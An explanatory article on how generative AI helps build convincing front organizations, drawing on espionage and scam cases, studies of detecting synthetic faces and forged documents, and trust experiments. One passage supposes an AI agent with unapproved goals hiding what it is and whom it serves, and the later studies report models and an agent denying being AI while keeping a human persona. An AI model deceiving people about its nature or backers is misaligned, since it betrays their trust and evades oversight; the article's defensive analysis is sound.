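# How well AI can fabricate a credible front organization

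## What a front organization must do to be believed

A front organization is a company, research body or agency that people present as genuine to hide whom it serves or what it is for. Intelligence services use fronts to recruit sources, and criminals use them to move money. A front needs at least some of what a real organization has: a name, a website, staff who answer letters and calls, and perhaps a legal registration, a bank account and an address. Generative AI now makes several of these easy to produce. How much that helps a deceiver depends on what people check before they trust a stranger. Fronts built without AI best show what those checks are.

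The terms "front" and "shell" overlap. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), a report by the FATF and the Egmont Group, two international bodies that work against money laundering, defines a shell company as an incorporated company with no independent operations, significant assets, ongoing business or employees. It defines a front company as a fully functioning business that disguises illicit finance. A CIA account of the business entities the agency itself used, archived by The Black Vault, a site that publishes US government documents, includes companies that really traded, companies that only seemed to, and "notional" entities that had bank accounts but no legal standing. In this wider sense, a front may have no legal form, unlike a shell. The wider sense suits espionage, which usually needs to hide an employer rather than a flow of money.

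Ordinary fraud differs from a front mostly in how it ends. A fake shop takes the payment and vanishes, and the customer soon realizes he was cheated. The people behind a front may keep every promise they make. They assign work and pay for it, so the person who gets the money has no reason to complain. The line is blurry, since a fake shop also hides its purpose, but this difference explains why a front can run for years without its victims realizing they are victims.

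Three kinds of front organization matter most here. A fake employer or consultancy gives a stranger a reason to offer money for information. A fake researcher or research body gives a reason to ask questions, share drafts and request data. A fake public agency, such as a ministry, regulator or legislative committee, can make requests that people feel some duty to answer.

### Consultancies built by hand

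Jun Wei Yeo, also known as Dickson Yeo, was a doctoral student in public policy at the National University of Singapore when Chinese intelligence recruited him after he gave a talk in Beijing in 2015. The Justice Department's *Statement of Offense*, whose facts Yeo agreed to when he pleaded guilty in 2020, says that an intelligence operative told him in 2018 to create a fake consulting company and advertise jobs on a job-search site. Yeo gave the company the name of a prominent American consulting firm. He later told investigators that he received more than 400 résumés, 90% of them from US military and government personnel with security clearances. Both figures come from Yeo, although the Justice Department's *Singaporean National Pleads Guilty to Acting in the United States* states the 90% as fact.

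After that, the company played a surprisingly small part in the recruiting. The statement describes three recruits, and only one of them, an Army officer assigned to the Pentagon, answered the job advertisement. Yeo found the other two, a civilian who worked with the Air Force on the F-35B aircraft and a State Department employee, on a professional networking site. He met the officer several times in the United States and paid at least $2,000 into the officer's wife's bank account for a report on how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China. The State Department employee got $1,000 or $2,000 for a report on a serving cabinet member. Yeo told his recruits that the reports were for clients in Asia.

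The statement mentions no office, colleagues or website for the firm, but it does say that Yeo lived in the Washington area for about six months in 2019 and went to think-tank events. His recruits probably trusted him, a real person with a real academic background, more than they trusted the company. The statement records no recruit who saw through the story. The scheme ended in November 2019, when law enforcement stopped Yeo at an American airport as he arrived to ask the officer for classified material. The statement doesn't explain how investigators had come to suspect him. A federal court sentenced him to 14 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*.

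A network that surfaced in 2025 relied much more on the organizations themselves. On February 6, soon after mass layoffs of US federal workers began, Wavemax Innov advertised jobs on Craigslist for those who had been laid off. It was supposedly a nonprofit research organization in Singapore. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national-security think tank in Washington, had found a related firm while searching LinkedIn for consulting jobs. FDD (2025) tied five companies to a single server that hosted nothing else. Only one of them, a Chinese internet services firm called Smiao Intelligence, appeared to be real. The others posed as a headhunter, a Japanese policy consultancy, a geopolitical risk consultancy called RiverMerge Strategies, and Wavemax itself.

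The fronts were poorly made. Three of the four websites partly copied those of real businesses, and the one for Wavemax, the supposed policy institute, copied a New Jersey roofing company's. RiverMerge displayed clients whose names and logos came from design samples on social media. *Secretive Chinese network tries to lure fired US federal workers* (Vicens, 2025), a Reuters report, describes visits to the companies' addresses. Wavemax's address in Singapore was a vacant field, and RiverMerge's led to a hostel on a college campus, where nobody could find the company. RiverMerge's American phone number no longer worked. A Reuters reporter wrote to RiverMerge and identified himself as a reporter. Someone using the name William Wells replied and asked whether he was looking for a job.

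One RiverMerge advertisement on LinkedIn showed more than 200 applications. RiverMerge also passed a check of the Colorado company register, which listed a company of that name at the address on its website. The filing dated from June 2024, about a month after someone registered the web domain, so it showed little more than that someone had filed a form.

Neither investigation established what the network achieved. Reuters could not determine whether the Chinese government was behind it or whether any former federal worker took a job, and the Chinese embassy said China knew nothing of the companies. FDD infers from the methods and the Chinese infrastructure that this was an intelligence operation, which is reasonable but unproven. The network is also an imperfect example of work done without AI, because a detection tool rated RiverMerge's short analyses as very likely AI-generated, although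 such tools make mistakes.

An older group of sites, described by FDD (2025) in a September memo, provides a cleaner baseline because it dates back to December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and FDD found no sign of AI in it. One firm's chief executive was "John Doe". A so-called Institute of International Studies had a partner called "James Doe" and staff photographs taken from website templates. The prose was stilted, and three of the firms, which claimed to be in Taiwan or Hong Kong, were missing from the corporate registries that FDD searched. One was still recruiting in June 2025. FDD takes this as a hint that the operation had brought some return, but it might equally mean that the sites cost almost nothing to leave running.

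Fronts this bad are still useful, mostly because they only have to convince a few of the people they reach, for long enough, and those people often want a job. A front doesn't have to convince an investigator. The number of people reached can be large. FDD's May memo cites German intelligence for at least 10,000 Germans whom Beijing targeted through LinkedIn, and British intelligence for more than 20,000 Britons. The requests also start small. NZSIS's *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin*, New Zealand's notice of a warning that five allied countries' security services issued in June 2026, describes a request for an article on a harmless topic, followed by slowly more sensitive requests. Someone who writes a harmless article for $300 doesn't need much proof that the client exists, and by the time the requests are sensitive enough to call for proof, the client has already paid him.

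### Borrowing a name and inventing one

Yeo's company had a real firm's name, and RiverMerge had a name that belonged to nobody else. The two choices fail in different ways.

An impersonator poses as an existing person or organization and immediately gains its reputation. In September 2025, hackers linked to China sent emails in the name of Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, asking for "input" on draft sanctions legislation. The emails went to US officials, companies, law firms, think tanks and at least one foreign government. In a law firm's client alert, *Chinese Cyber Actors Impersonate House Committee Chair*, Desai, Mariotti and colleagues (2025) wrote that the campaign was sophisticated because of its credibility, not its technique. The hackers didn't have to persuade anyone that the committee existed or that it might want an opinion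 on sanctions. But a recipient can expose the deception by contacting Moolenaar's office through a number found elsewhere. The office may also hear of the campaign and warn everyone else.

When a front organization is invented, there is no original that people could call to expose it. It also starts with no reputation, so its makers must produce every reason to believe in it. They can write the website themselves in an afternoon, but they can't as easily produce the outside evidence that builds up over years of activity, such as old filings, former employees or citations.

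The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) has encountered both invented organizations and impersonation of a real one. After it published an investigation into China's repression of dissidents abroad, two purported consultancies wrote to its reporters, according to ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*. Someone calling himself William Harrison, of a Singapore firm, offered $300 an article. When he moved the conversation to WhatsApp, his contact details showed a different, Chinese name. Meanwhile, other people were posing as ICIJ journalists in messages to activists and Taiwanese officials. ICIJ could examine those messages with Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates digital threats, and confirm that its journalists had not sent them, but nobody could similarly disown the messages from Harrison's firm.

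Many fronts mix invention with impersonation. FDD's *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (2026) describes an apparently invented advisory body that displayed the registration number of an unrelated London charity. Anyone who looked up the number would have found that charity instead. Borrowed details give an invented front the same weakness as an impersonator, because people can compare it with the real organization.

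### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Whether a website, a registration or a phone call should reassure anyone depends on how often fakes have the same thing. Bayes' rule puts this into a short formula:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the organization is fake divided by the probability that it is real. Prior odds are the odds before looking at a piece of evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the organization is fake divided by its probability if the organization is real. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, a ratio far below 1 is good reason to trust the organization, and a ratio far above 1 is good reason not to trust it.

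Suppose 20% of the approaches an official receives are fake, so the prior odds that any one of them is fake are 0.25. Every figure in this example is illustrative; nobody has measured them.

| What the official finds | Real firms that have it | Fakes that have it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a fake afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A polished website, when few fakes manage one | 95% | 30% | 0.32 | about 7% |
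| A polished website, when most fakes manage one | 95% | 90% | 0.95 | about 19% |
| A ten-year filing history | 60% | 2% | 0.03 | under 1% |

In the top row the ratio is 0.30 / 0.95, or about 0.32. Multiplying it by 0.25 gives odds of 0.079, which is a probability of about 7%. If AI raises the share of fakes with a good website from 30% to 90%, seeing the same website barely changes the official's initial estimate, and he may not know he has lost a useful test. The filing history is still useful because few invented firms have one, which has to do with [time and with who holds the records](#).

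A shoddy site loses more value as a warning than a polished one loses as reassurance. When 70% of fakes and 5% of real firms have a shoddy site, the ratio is 14, and seeing one raises the probability of a fake to 78%. Once 90% of fakes look polished, the ratio falls to 2 and the probability rises only to 33%, and most fakes no longer show this warning at all. "John Doe" and the roofing company's web pages were warnings of this sort, and a language model would help someone avoid such mistakes.

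One mistake in using the formula is to multiply ratios for pieces of evidence that share a source. A website, a set of staff biographies and a well-written letter might each seem to deserve a ratio of 0.32, and multiplying the three brings the probability of a fake under 1%, as low as the filing history does. But if one person with one AI model made all three, the second and third add very little to the first.

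The other trap concerns impersonators, because the 2% in the table covers only invented organizations. If someone poses as a real firm with a ten-year filing history, an official who checks will find those filings in the register. The official then needs evidence that the person writing to him represents that firm, which the firm's age doesn't provide.

Checks can expose a front organization only if someone does them. Defense One (2026) reports that in late 2025 a sham consultancy offered a former senior State Department official money for an assessment of US priorities in Venezuela. Published research had already connected the firm to a network of fake companies.

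### Tool, partial automation, agent

AI can help run a front organization to quite different degrees. At the low end, a person runs the front and uses AI as a tool. This is the usual pattern in the cases that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) collects, where offenders combine models with ordinary websites and social media accounts. Fake consultants, for instance, have used models for biographies and translation. The person still decides whom to approach and responds when something odd happens.

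In a partly automated operation, software handles whole stages. It might find targets, write to them and keep up the correspondence, while people choose the aim, move the money and step in when a conversation goes wrong. The main advantage over using AI as a tool is scale, since one operator can supervise far more conversations than he could write.

At the far end is an AI agent, a model that uses tools such as email and a browser to pursue a goal over many steps, largely on its own. Yeo had a passport, a face and the use of a bank card, and his company only had to hide whom he worked for. An AI agent has no body or legal identity, so it would need a person's help with anything physical and with much that requires a signature. An agent that works openly for a known owner can ask for that help. But if an agent was pursuing something its developers had not approved, or served someone who wished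 to stay hidden, people might refuse once they knew. It would then have to hide what it is, whom it serves, or both. Fabricated organizations therefore bear on the risk from AI systems themselves, as well as on crime and espionage.

One man whom LinkedIn listed as a RiverMerge employee told Vicens that two contacts, "Eric" and "Will", paid him $1,000 or $2,000 every two or three months to post the firm's job advertisements. An AI agent with money could send a helper the same kind of instruction, but it could not have met the man in person, as Eric did at a networking event in China.

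## Websites, documents and staff profiles

Before replying to an unknown firm, a cautious person can check its website, its staff profiles and any certificates or letters it has sent. AI has made all of these easier to fake, some more than others.

### Text, design and logos

Stilted English used to be a common warning sign, but scammers now have a model write or translate for them, and the traces that remain mostly come from carelessness. One user in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) asked ChatGPT for text without em-dashes, to hide that AI had written it. In an article on a Ghanaian news site, someone had later removed the dashes and left a garbled sentence. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026) describes a similar slip at the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel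 that OpenAI considers the core of a Russian influence operation. Its English articles contained the word "svetofor", which means traffic light in several Slavic languages. Such errors are still good evidence, but their absence proves very little.

Websites have also become easier to make. Manjeet Rege, who directs a center for applied AI at the University of St. Thomas, says in The Spokesman-Review's *Employment seekers and businesses navigate rise in AI-fueled fake job postings* that a convincing one takes minutes. This is an expert's remark, not a measurement, and templates made passable websites easy to build long before generative AI.

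AI probably matters more because it removes a lead that investigators used to have. FDD could trace RiverMerge's client logos and Wavemax's web pages to the originals. When a model draws a new logo, as ChatGPT did for a scammer running a fake dating service called Klub Romantis, investigators have no original to trace.

An impersonator can reuse a real company's logo. In 2026, fraudsters sent job seekers text messages in the name of Doherty Staffing Solutions, an agency in Minneapolis. Some of the advertisements showed the real Doherty logo, and all of the women pictured as recruiters were named "Emma Smith". An outside consultant examined the pictures and concluded that AI had produced them. The fraudsters offered remote jobs matched to each person's interests and wanted Social Security and bank account numbers in return. Billy Doherty, the firm's president, said the result looked "fantastic"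 to the naked eye.

Using the same name for several faces is an obvious mistake, but a person who received only one message couldn't have noticed it. Doherty's staff discovered the scheme when strangers called the office about texts that nobody there had sent. The Spokesman-Review doesn't report how many people gave out their details.

### Operation False Witness

"False Witness" is OpenAI's name for a scam against people who had already lost money to fraud. The operators, very likely in Cambodia, posed as lawyers who could get the money back. They used ChatGPT to write material for at least six fake law firms and promoted the firms through social media accounts and online ads. They also posed as real attorneys and as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

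The scammers apparently took the fictitious lawyers' profile pictures from social media or generated them with AI, and some of the same lawyers appeared at several firms. One website imitated the IC3's, but its complaint button led to a Telegram account. Some of the scammers had ChatGPT make documents, including attorney registration records and a New York State Bar Association membership card. They also produced confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking outside help.

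In their messages, the scammers claimed to work under the supervision of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and has no role in recovering money from scams. They promised to charge nothing until victims had recovered all their money. Then they asked for a 15% "service fee", a deposit to activate an account or a consultation fee, and told victims how to pay in cryptocurrency.

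OpenAI lists several signs that the firms were fraudulent. Its investigators found no evidence of state bar licenses, the web domains didn't fit law firms, and the street addresses did not appear to exist. The firms also directed clients to contact their lawyers through messaging apps. People can notice these signs without judging whether a photograph or a card looks genuine.

A lawyer's registration is good evidence because someone other than the lawyer keeps the list. A copy sent by the lawyer is not independent evidence, however official it looks, as the forged registration records show. A victim who searched the list directly should not have found the supposed lawyer. The scammers who posed as real attorneys would have passed this check, as impersonators generally do.

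The scammers mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets, sometimes asking for "American English" or the style of a lawyer. Forgery was a small part of their use of it, and OpenAI doesn't claim that its models built the websites. The scammers' own messages suggest that individual victims lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm issued public warnings. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another such group, a Cambodian network that also impersonated law enforcement. OpenAI began to investigate that network after a lead from WhatsApp.

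### Staff photographs and biographies

Much of the research on synthetic faces used generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one neural network makes faces and improves until a second network has trouble telling them from real ones. Nightingale and Farid (2022) found that people considered such faces more trustworthy than real ones. Miller and colleagues (2023) described "AI hyperrealism", in which people judge synthetic faces to be real more often than photographs of actual people. They attributed this to the synthetic faces being more average, which makes them seem familiar and harder to remember.

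Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested whether people who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces are also better at spotting synthetic ones. They showed faces one at a time to 63 of these "super-recognizers" and two groups of ordinary participants, 123 people in all, and asked whether each face was real. The super-recognizers identified 41% of the synthetic faces, and the ordinary groups identified 31% and 30%. All groups leaned toward answering "real". When the researchers corrected for this, the super-recognizers were at chance and the ordinary participants were below it, meaning they called real faces fake more often than they called synthetic faces fake.

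The researchers then gave new participants a five-minute lesson that pointed out typical errors, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or a strange hairline, and let them practice on ten faces with feedback. Afterward, super-recognizers caught 64% of the synthetic faces and ordinary participants caught 51%, though ordinary participants' overall accuracy was still no better than chance. Nightingale and Farid had found a gain of about 10% from a similar lesson. Such lessons can only help while generators still make visible errors.

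Studies with newer kinds of generator disagree sharply on how well people can spot AI-made images. In Pavão (2025), *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, 165 people classified images as real or AI-made and were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. In Kim and Kim (2026), *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, 1,664 adults judged real portraits and AI recreations of them from July 2025, and were right 85.2% of the time.

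The choice of images may explain much of the gap. Pavão chose difficult cases, while many of Kim and Kim's participants noticed a painting-like look or odd texture in the AI portraits. Someone who builds a fake staff page needs only a few faces and can discard the bad ones, so Pavão's test is probably closer to what a target would see. Kim and Kim's result still shows that some people can tell. Age also made a large difference in their data, where people in their twenties were right 88.5% of the time and people in their sixties 65.9%. Participants in all these experiments knew to look for fakes, which someone reading about a possible employer usually doesn't.

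AI models have recently become better at this task than people. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 198 portraits from the same experiment. In June 2026, the best models only matched young adults. About four weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 synthetic portraits, but it also labeled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI-made. When the researchers changed the labeled examples that each model saw first, about a quarter of the verdicts changed at least once over six runs. The portraits were a year old by then, and newer ones may be harder to detect.

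Such detectors don't help against a stolen photograph, because the photograph is real. Finding the original can expose it. OpenAI's investigators searched for the picture of a supposed academic who wrote for African news sites and found it on the profile of a law student in St. Petersburg. A search for a generated face finds nothing because there is no original, but a search for an honest person with little presence online would also find nothing.

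An impersonator could use AI to make new pictures of a real person. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports that this works, at least for celebrities. The researchers suspect that generators do best with the most famous people, whose pictures probably appear most often in the training data. If so, an ordinary employee of a small firm would be harder to depict convincingly.

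Biographies are easier to produce than faces. People usually check them by comparing a firm's staff page with LinkedIn, but a match adds almost no evidence if the same people wrote both. Nimbus Hub Consulting, a fake consultancy probably run from China, had LinkedIn profiles that matched some of the people on its "Our Team" page.

### Certificates, statements and identity documents

Garbled lettering used to give away AI-made certificates and notices. Newer image generators produce readable text in a plausible layout and can imitate a scan or a photograph of paper. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one such generator to make 600 images for a new test, *SynCred-Bench*, including official notices, certificates, invoices and news pages. They also collected 450 real images of the same kinds. People caught 63% of the fakes by majority vote but wrongly flagged 27% of the real images.

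Fifteen general AI models did worse than people on average, catching 31.2% of the fakes, but their results varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 69.5% and wrongly flagged only 4% of the real images. The best commercial detector caught 75.2% and wrongly flagged 0.9%. Free detectors were practically useless once the researchers limited false alarms to 5%. All the fakes came from one generator, so these figures may not hold for others.

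Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, studied why documents are hard for automated detectors. They had the same AI generators recreate 545 photographs of documents and 545 of ordinary scenes. Six detectors were on average about 7% worse at telling real from AI-made documents than real from AI-made scenes. Documents are largely blank background, with little to detect. The useful traces are mostly around the text, and the many detectors that examine only the center of an image can miss them. Training the detectors on documents narrowed the gap but did not close it.

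Photographs that support a claim raise the same problem. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, showed 136 people real and AI-made pictures of the sort that appear in civil disputes, such as damaged goods, deliveries and receipts. Participants told real from fake correctly 64.8% of the time overall, but did no better than chance on pictures from the two best generators. Four AI models never called a genuine picture fake, but they caught an average of only 5.9% of the fakes from the hardest generator to detect. Because they miss so many fakes, their judgment that a picture is genuine is very weak evidence.

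AI can also alter a real document instead of generating an image of one. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) started with 47 genuine bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms from one consenting person. AI agents replaced his name, address and identifying numbers with those of three invented loan applicants and left the amounts and dates unchanged. The researchers gave each of three experienced loan reviewers one applicant's files, without saying that anything was false.

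The reviewers returned 132 judgments and passed 115 files as clear. They identified something that the forgery had caused in only 14 judgments (10.6%), and each time it was numbers that disagreed, such as an account number that changed within a statement or a taxpayer number that differed between forms. No reviewer caught a forgery by its appearance. Reviewers complained that some statements looked cropped or had inconsistent backgrounds, but the genuine statements looked the same.

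Reviewers often missed contradictions in the files. They reported them in 9 of 23 judgments when a single file contradicted itself, but in only 5 of 78 when finding the contradiction required comparing files.

Three reviewers are too few to establish a general detection rate, and the researchers included no genuine files to measure false alarms. The paper also comes from Scam.ai, which has an interest in selling detection. The reviewers earned $25 or $30 for what the researchers advertised as one to three hours of work, which leaves between one and four minutes per file. A professional lender might take longer, but a job seeker who gets a contract from a new employer probably wouldn't.

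Identity documents are harder to fake when someone examines them properly. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents? (2026)* reports tests of several open-source image models. Their forgeries could convince at first glance but lacked physical and material features that forensic examiners look for. The paper concludes that these models, if unmodified, are a limited threat to checks that examine such features. This conclusion doesn't cover commercial models or a recipient who only sees a small picture in an email. Even experts can't reach a reliable verdict when image quality is too poor, so the paper recommends requiring high resolution and comparing the document with trusted records.

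### Which of these items still carry weight

The detection tests allow a rough comparison using the likelihood ratio, which is the share of AI-made images a judge flags divided by the share of real images the same judge flags.

| Judge | Images | AI-made ones flagged | Real ones flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults (Kim and colleagues) | Portraits | 84.7% | 14.3% | 5.9 |
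| Claude Fable 5 (Kim and colleagues) | Portraits | 100% | 22.7% | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Kim and colleagues) | Portraits | 87.1% | 1.5% | about 57 |
| People, by majority vote (Yang and colleagues) | Documents and notices | 63.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 |
| Best commercial detector (Yang and colleagues) | Documents and notices | 75.2% | 0.9% | about 84 |

The two high ratios are uncertain because they depend on very few false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol's ratio is based on one false alarm among 66 real photographs.

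A larger problem with these detectors is that they indicate whether an image is AI-made, not whether the organization is fake. An honest small firm may use AI portraits to avoid paying a photographer. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of fake firms and 15% of real ones do this. Even a perfect detector would then flag fake firms only four times as often as real ones. If an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a firm is fake, an AI portrait would raise that to 50%. A genuine photograph would lower it only to about 11%, since 40% of fake firms would have one too.

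An AI-made license or bank statement is much stronger evidence of a front than an AI-made portrait, because an honest firm has almost no reason to make one. But a document that looks real is only weak evidence that the firm is honest. In the test by Yang and colleagues, people accepted 37% of the fakes and 73% of the real images, so they accepted fakes about half as often as real images. That makes a convincing document weaker evidence of honesty than a polished website was in the earlier example, when few fake firms had one.

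Good prose, a tidy website, a logo and a page of smiling staff are almost no evidence that a firm is genuine. Contradictions still count against a firm, if someone looks for them. The most useful details on a website or certificate are those a reader can check with someone else, such as a license number, an address or the name of a real person. The Burke Institute, for example, listed Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, among its experts. When Fortune phoned her, she said she had no connection with it. At least two of the other experts it listed had died before it was founded.

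## Written outreach and long correspondence

A convincing staff page is of little use until the target sees it, so someone from the front usually has to write to them. This used to take a writer who knew the target's language well, had time to read about each target and could keep an invented life consistent for weeks. A language model can do much of this work and lets one operator write under many names at once.

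Criminals already use language models to write to victims in romance-baiting scams. The scammers pose as friends or lovers for weeks or months before steering the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders of such operations in Southeast Asia, mostly low-level workers who had survived trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims or built their trust, nearly all by text.

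The researchers also asked about AI from late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in that period reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to improve the tone of rough drafts, translate messages into languages such as Arabic and French, and draft replies to victims' messages. Fewer than 35% of the insiders described early trials of automation, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. The researchers heard of no operation that left all the trust-building to a model, and insiders said trafficked labor was still cheaper.

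Two intelligence operations that OpenAI discovered used ChatGPT in much the same way, apparently with less success.

### VAGue Focus

In June 2025, OpenAI described a small network of ChatGPT accounts that it called "VAGue Focus". The users, likely in China, wrote their prompts in Chinese and mostly worked during mainland business hours. They produced messages from supposed employees of three organizations: Focus Lens News, which called itself an independent European outlet for analysis and reporting; Visionary Advisory Group (VAG), whose website placed it in Turkey and offered geopolitical consulting; and BrightWave Media Europe. The operators themselves described all three as fronts for collecting and analyzing intelligence.

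The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write posts and biographies for X accounts that posed as journalists and geopolitical analysts. They also used it to translate Chinese messages into English, and these messages seemed designed to draw information out of people. Some appeared on X as public replies to journalists and researchers. Others looked like private messages, and OpenAI couldn't find them online. One said VAG wanted information about US economic and financial policy and would pay $2,000 an hour for an interview, though there is no evidence that it could have paid. The operators also translated offers to buy classified documents, which is a much blunter approach than the slow one the Five Eyes bulletin describes.

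They also translated a letter to a US senator about an official's nomination. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone sent it.

ChatGPT gave the operators good English, but they still made mistakes elsewhere. The menu on the English version of VAG's website still had "contact us" in Chinese characters, the only Chinese text on the site. Several of the supposed Focus Lens journalists also listed VAG as an employer, which made Focus Lens look less like an independent news outlet.

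The operators claimed, in what resembled marketing material, that they used machine learning to find influential people and social engineering to recruit intelligence sources. OpenAI found nine X accounts and one web domain. Only the Focus Lens News account had many followers, about 17,000, and the operators had probably taken it over from someone else.

Based on how the accounts used ChatGPT, OpenAI thought they had limited success getting targets to reply. It had no evidence that the operators ever sent the offers of money, and it couldn't determine whether anyone handed over information. This evidence is limited because OpenAI would normally see a reply only if an operator pasted it into ChatGPT. Few signs of replies still suggest few replies, since operators who needed a model to write English probably often wanted one to read it too, but they could have used another translator.

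### Silver Lining Playbook

Nimbus Hub Consulting, the fake consultancy whose LinkedIn profiles matched its "Our Team" page, relied on email. OpenAI described the operation in February 2026 and named it "Silver Lining Playbook". A small set of ChatGPT accounts drafted emails from the firm's supposed employees to state-level US officials and to policy analysts in business and finance. The emails invited recipients to paid consultations, where they would interpret policy and advise the firm's clients. One account also wrote as a representative of a Shanghai organization that promotes exchanges with the United States.

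The operators wanted each email to cite the recipient's public-sector background as proof that he was right for the role. In one case, they uploaded screenshots of the LinkedIn profile of an American in Shanghai and had the model write an email around that person's experience. The drafts usually promised good money for online work, with bonuses and referral rewards, but gave few details about the work. They often described it as relaxing and confidential. In all of the drafts, the operators tried to move the recipient to a video call, and someone using one of the accounts asked how to install live face-swap software.

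Personal detail of this kind used to be a modest sign of good faith because it showed that somebody had spent time on the recipient, but now it shows only that the sender had access to a public profile. Genuine recruiters personalize their messages too, so such detail is probably about as likely to appear in a real message as in a fake one.

OpenAI could see clues in the prompts that recipients could not. The firm claimed to be in Hong Kong, where people typically write in traditional Chinese characters, but the operators wrote their prompts in the simplified characters used on the mainland. OpenAI suggests that recipients compare such offers with genuine ones, which usually have a verifiable job title, credible details about the employer, reasonable pay and a link to a real posting. The Nimbus drafts would have failed that comparison because their descriptions were vague and their terms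 generous. A link to a real posting is weaker evidence that an offer is genuine, because RiverMerge also had real postings on LinkedIn.

OpenAI could not determine whether the operators had sent the emails, and it found no evidence that any target replied. The case therefore shows what the operators intended and what a model would write for them, but not how well the emails worked.

Such requests are hard for an AI company to recognize because drafting a recruitment email looks like ordinary office work. OpenAI says this of some of the requests in this case, and it based its suspicion on the operators' fake corporate identity and their interest in geopolitics. Gressel and colleagues encountered the same difficulty when they ran three moderation tools on 250 synthetic romance-baiting conversations. None of the tools correctly identified any of the conversations, because the messages were simply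 friendly. The tools flagged a few, but for the wrong reasons, such as mistaking an affectionate joke for harassment.

### Passing for a person

In both intelligence cases, a human decided what to send. An AI agent that corresponded on its own would also have to pass for a person, at least with people who wouldn't knowingly deal with a machine.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested whether AI can pass for human in a text chat. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes their setup, a Turing test in which a judge chats with a human and a machine at the same time and then decides which is the human. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 56% of the time when the models were given a persona. Without one, both did much worse. Guessing would give 50%,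 so judges who faced GPT-4.5 with a persona did worse than chance. Both models are now old.

How often people mistake an AI for a human depends on the setting. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two earlier studies in which people talked to one partner at a time. In one, judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games at best and took actual humans for human in 66%. In the other, more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats and recognized a bot 60% of the time. In all of these studies, judges had only the conversation to go on, and none of the conversations lasted for days.

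Impersonating someone is harder when a front writes to people who know that person. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of the author's personal messages, and tried it on 20 of the author's friends and colleagues. Against a friend who was also imitating the author, the judges picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. Against the real author, they picked the author in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so the study doesn't show whether the imitation was good. Another study they cite found that imitations failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

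The rules also barred the judges' most effective test, which was to ask about shared memories. Players had to stick to a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, because a question about last year's birthday present would have ended the game at once. A colleague who gets a strange email can ask such a question. This protects people who know the sender, but most recipients of the emails sent in Representative Moolenaar's name had probably never exchanged a personal message with him, and an invented persona has no old friends who could ask.

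### A week of messages

Gressel and colleagues also ran an experiment on trust with 22 people from 12 countries, recruited mainly through a university. The participants believed the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent that ran mostly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner tried to get the participant to install a harmless app.

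Participants reported more trust in the AI partner than in the human partner (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and was not statistically significant for reliability. The AI partner persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) to install its app, while the human partner persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also sent most of their messages to the AI partner, and one called it "almost addictive".

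The agent made some bad mistakes. It forgot a participant's name and introduced itself twice to the same person, but it recovered with a short apology for being forgetful. Some participants had doubts, usually because the agent seemed to know too much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. One asked whether it was using AI to answer and believed its denial.

Asking a correspondent whether it is an AI is nearly worthless as a test. In a separate trial, the researchers instructed three commercial models to maintain a human persona, then asked each one five versions of the question, 20 times per version. The models never admitted to being AI. They date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. But a person would also deny being an AI, so the questioner learns very little from a denial.

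The comparison with human partners has weaknesses. The humans were university staff who did this as part of their regular job, after six hours of training. Real scammers have months of practice and might have done better. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some participants may have preferred the second. With only 22 participants, the compliance figures would change a lot if a few people had decided differently. The trust result is more reliable because each participant rated both partners.

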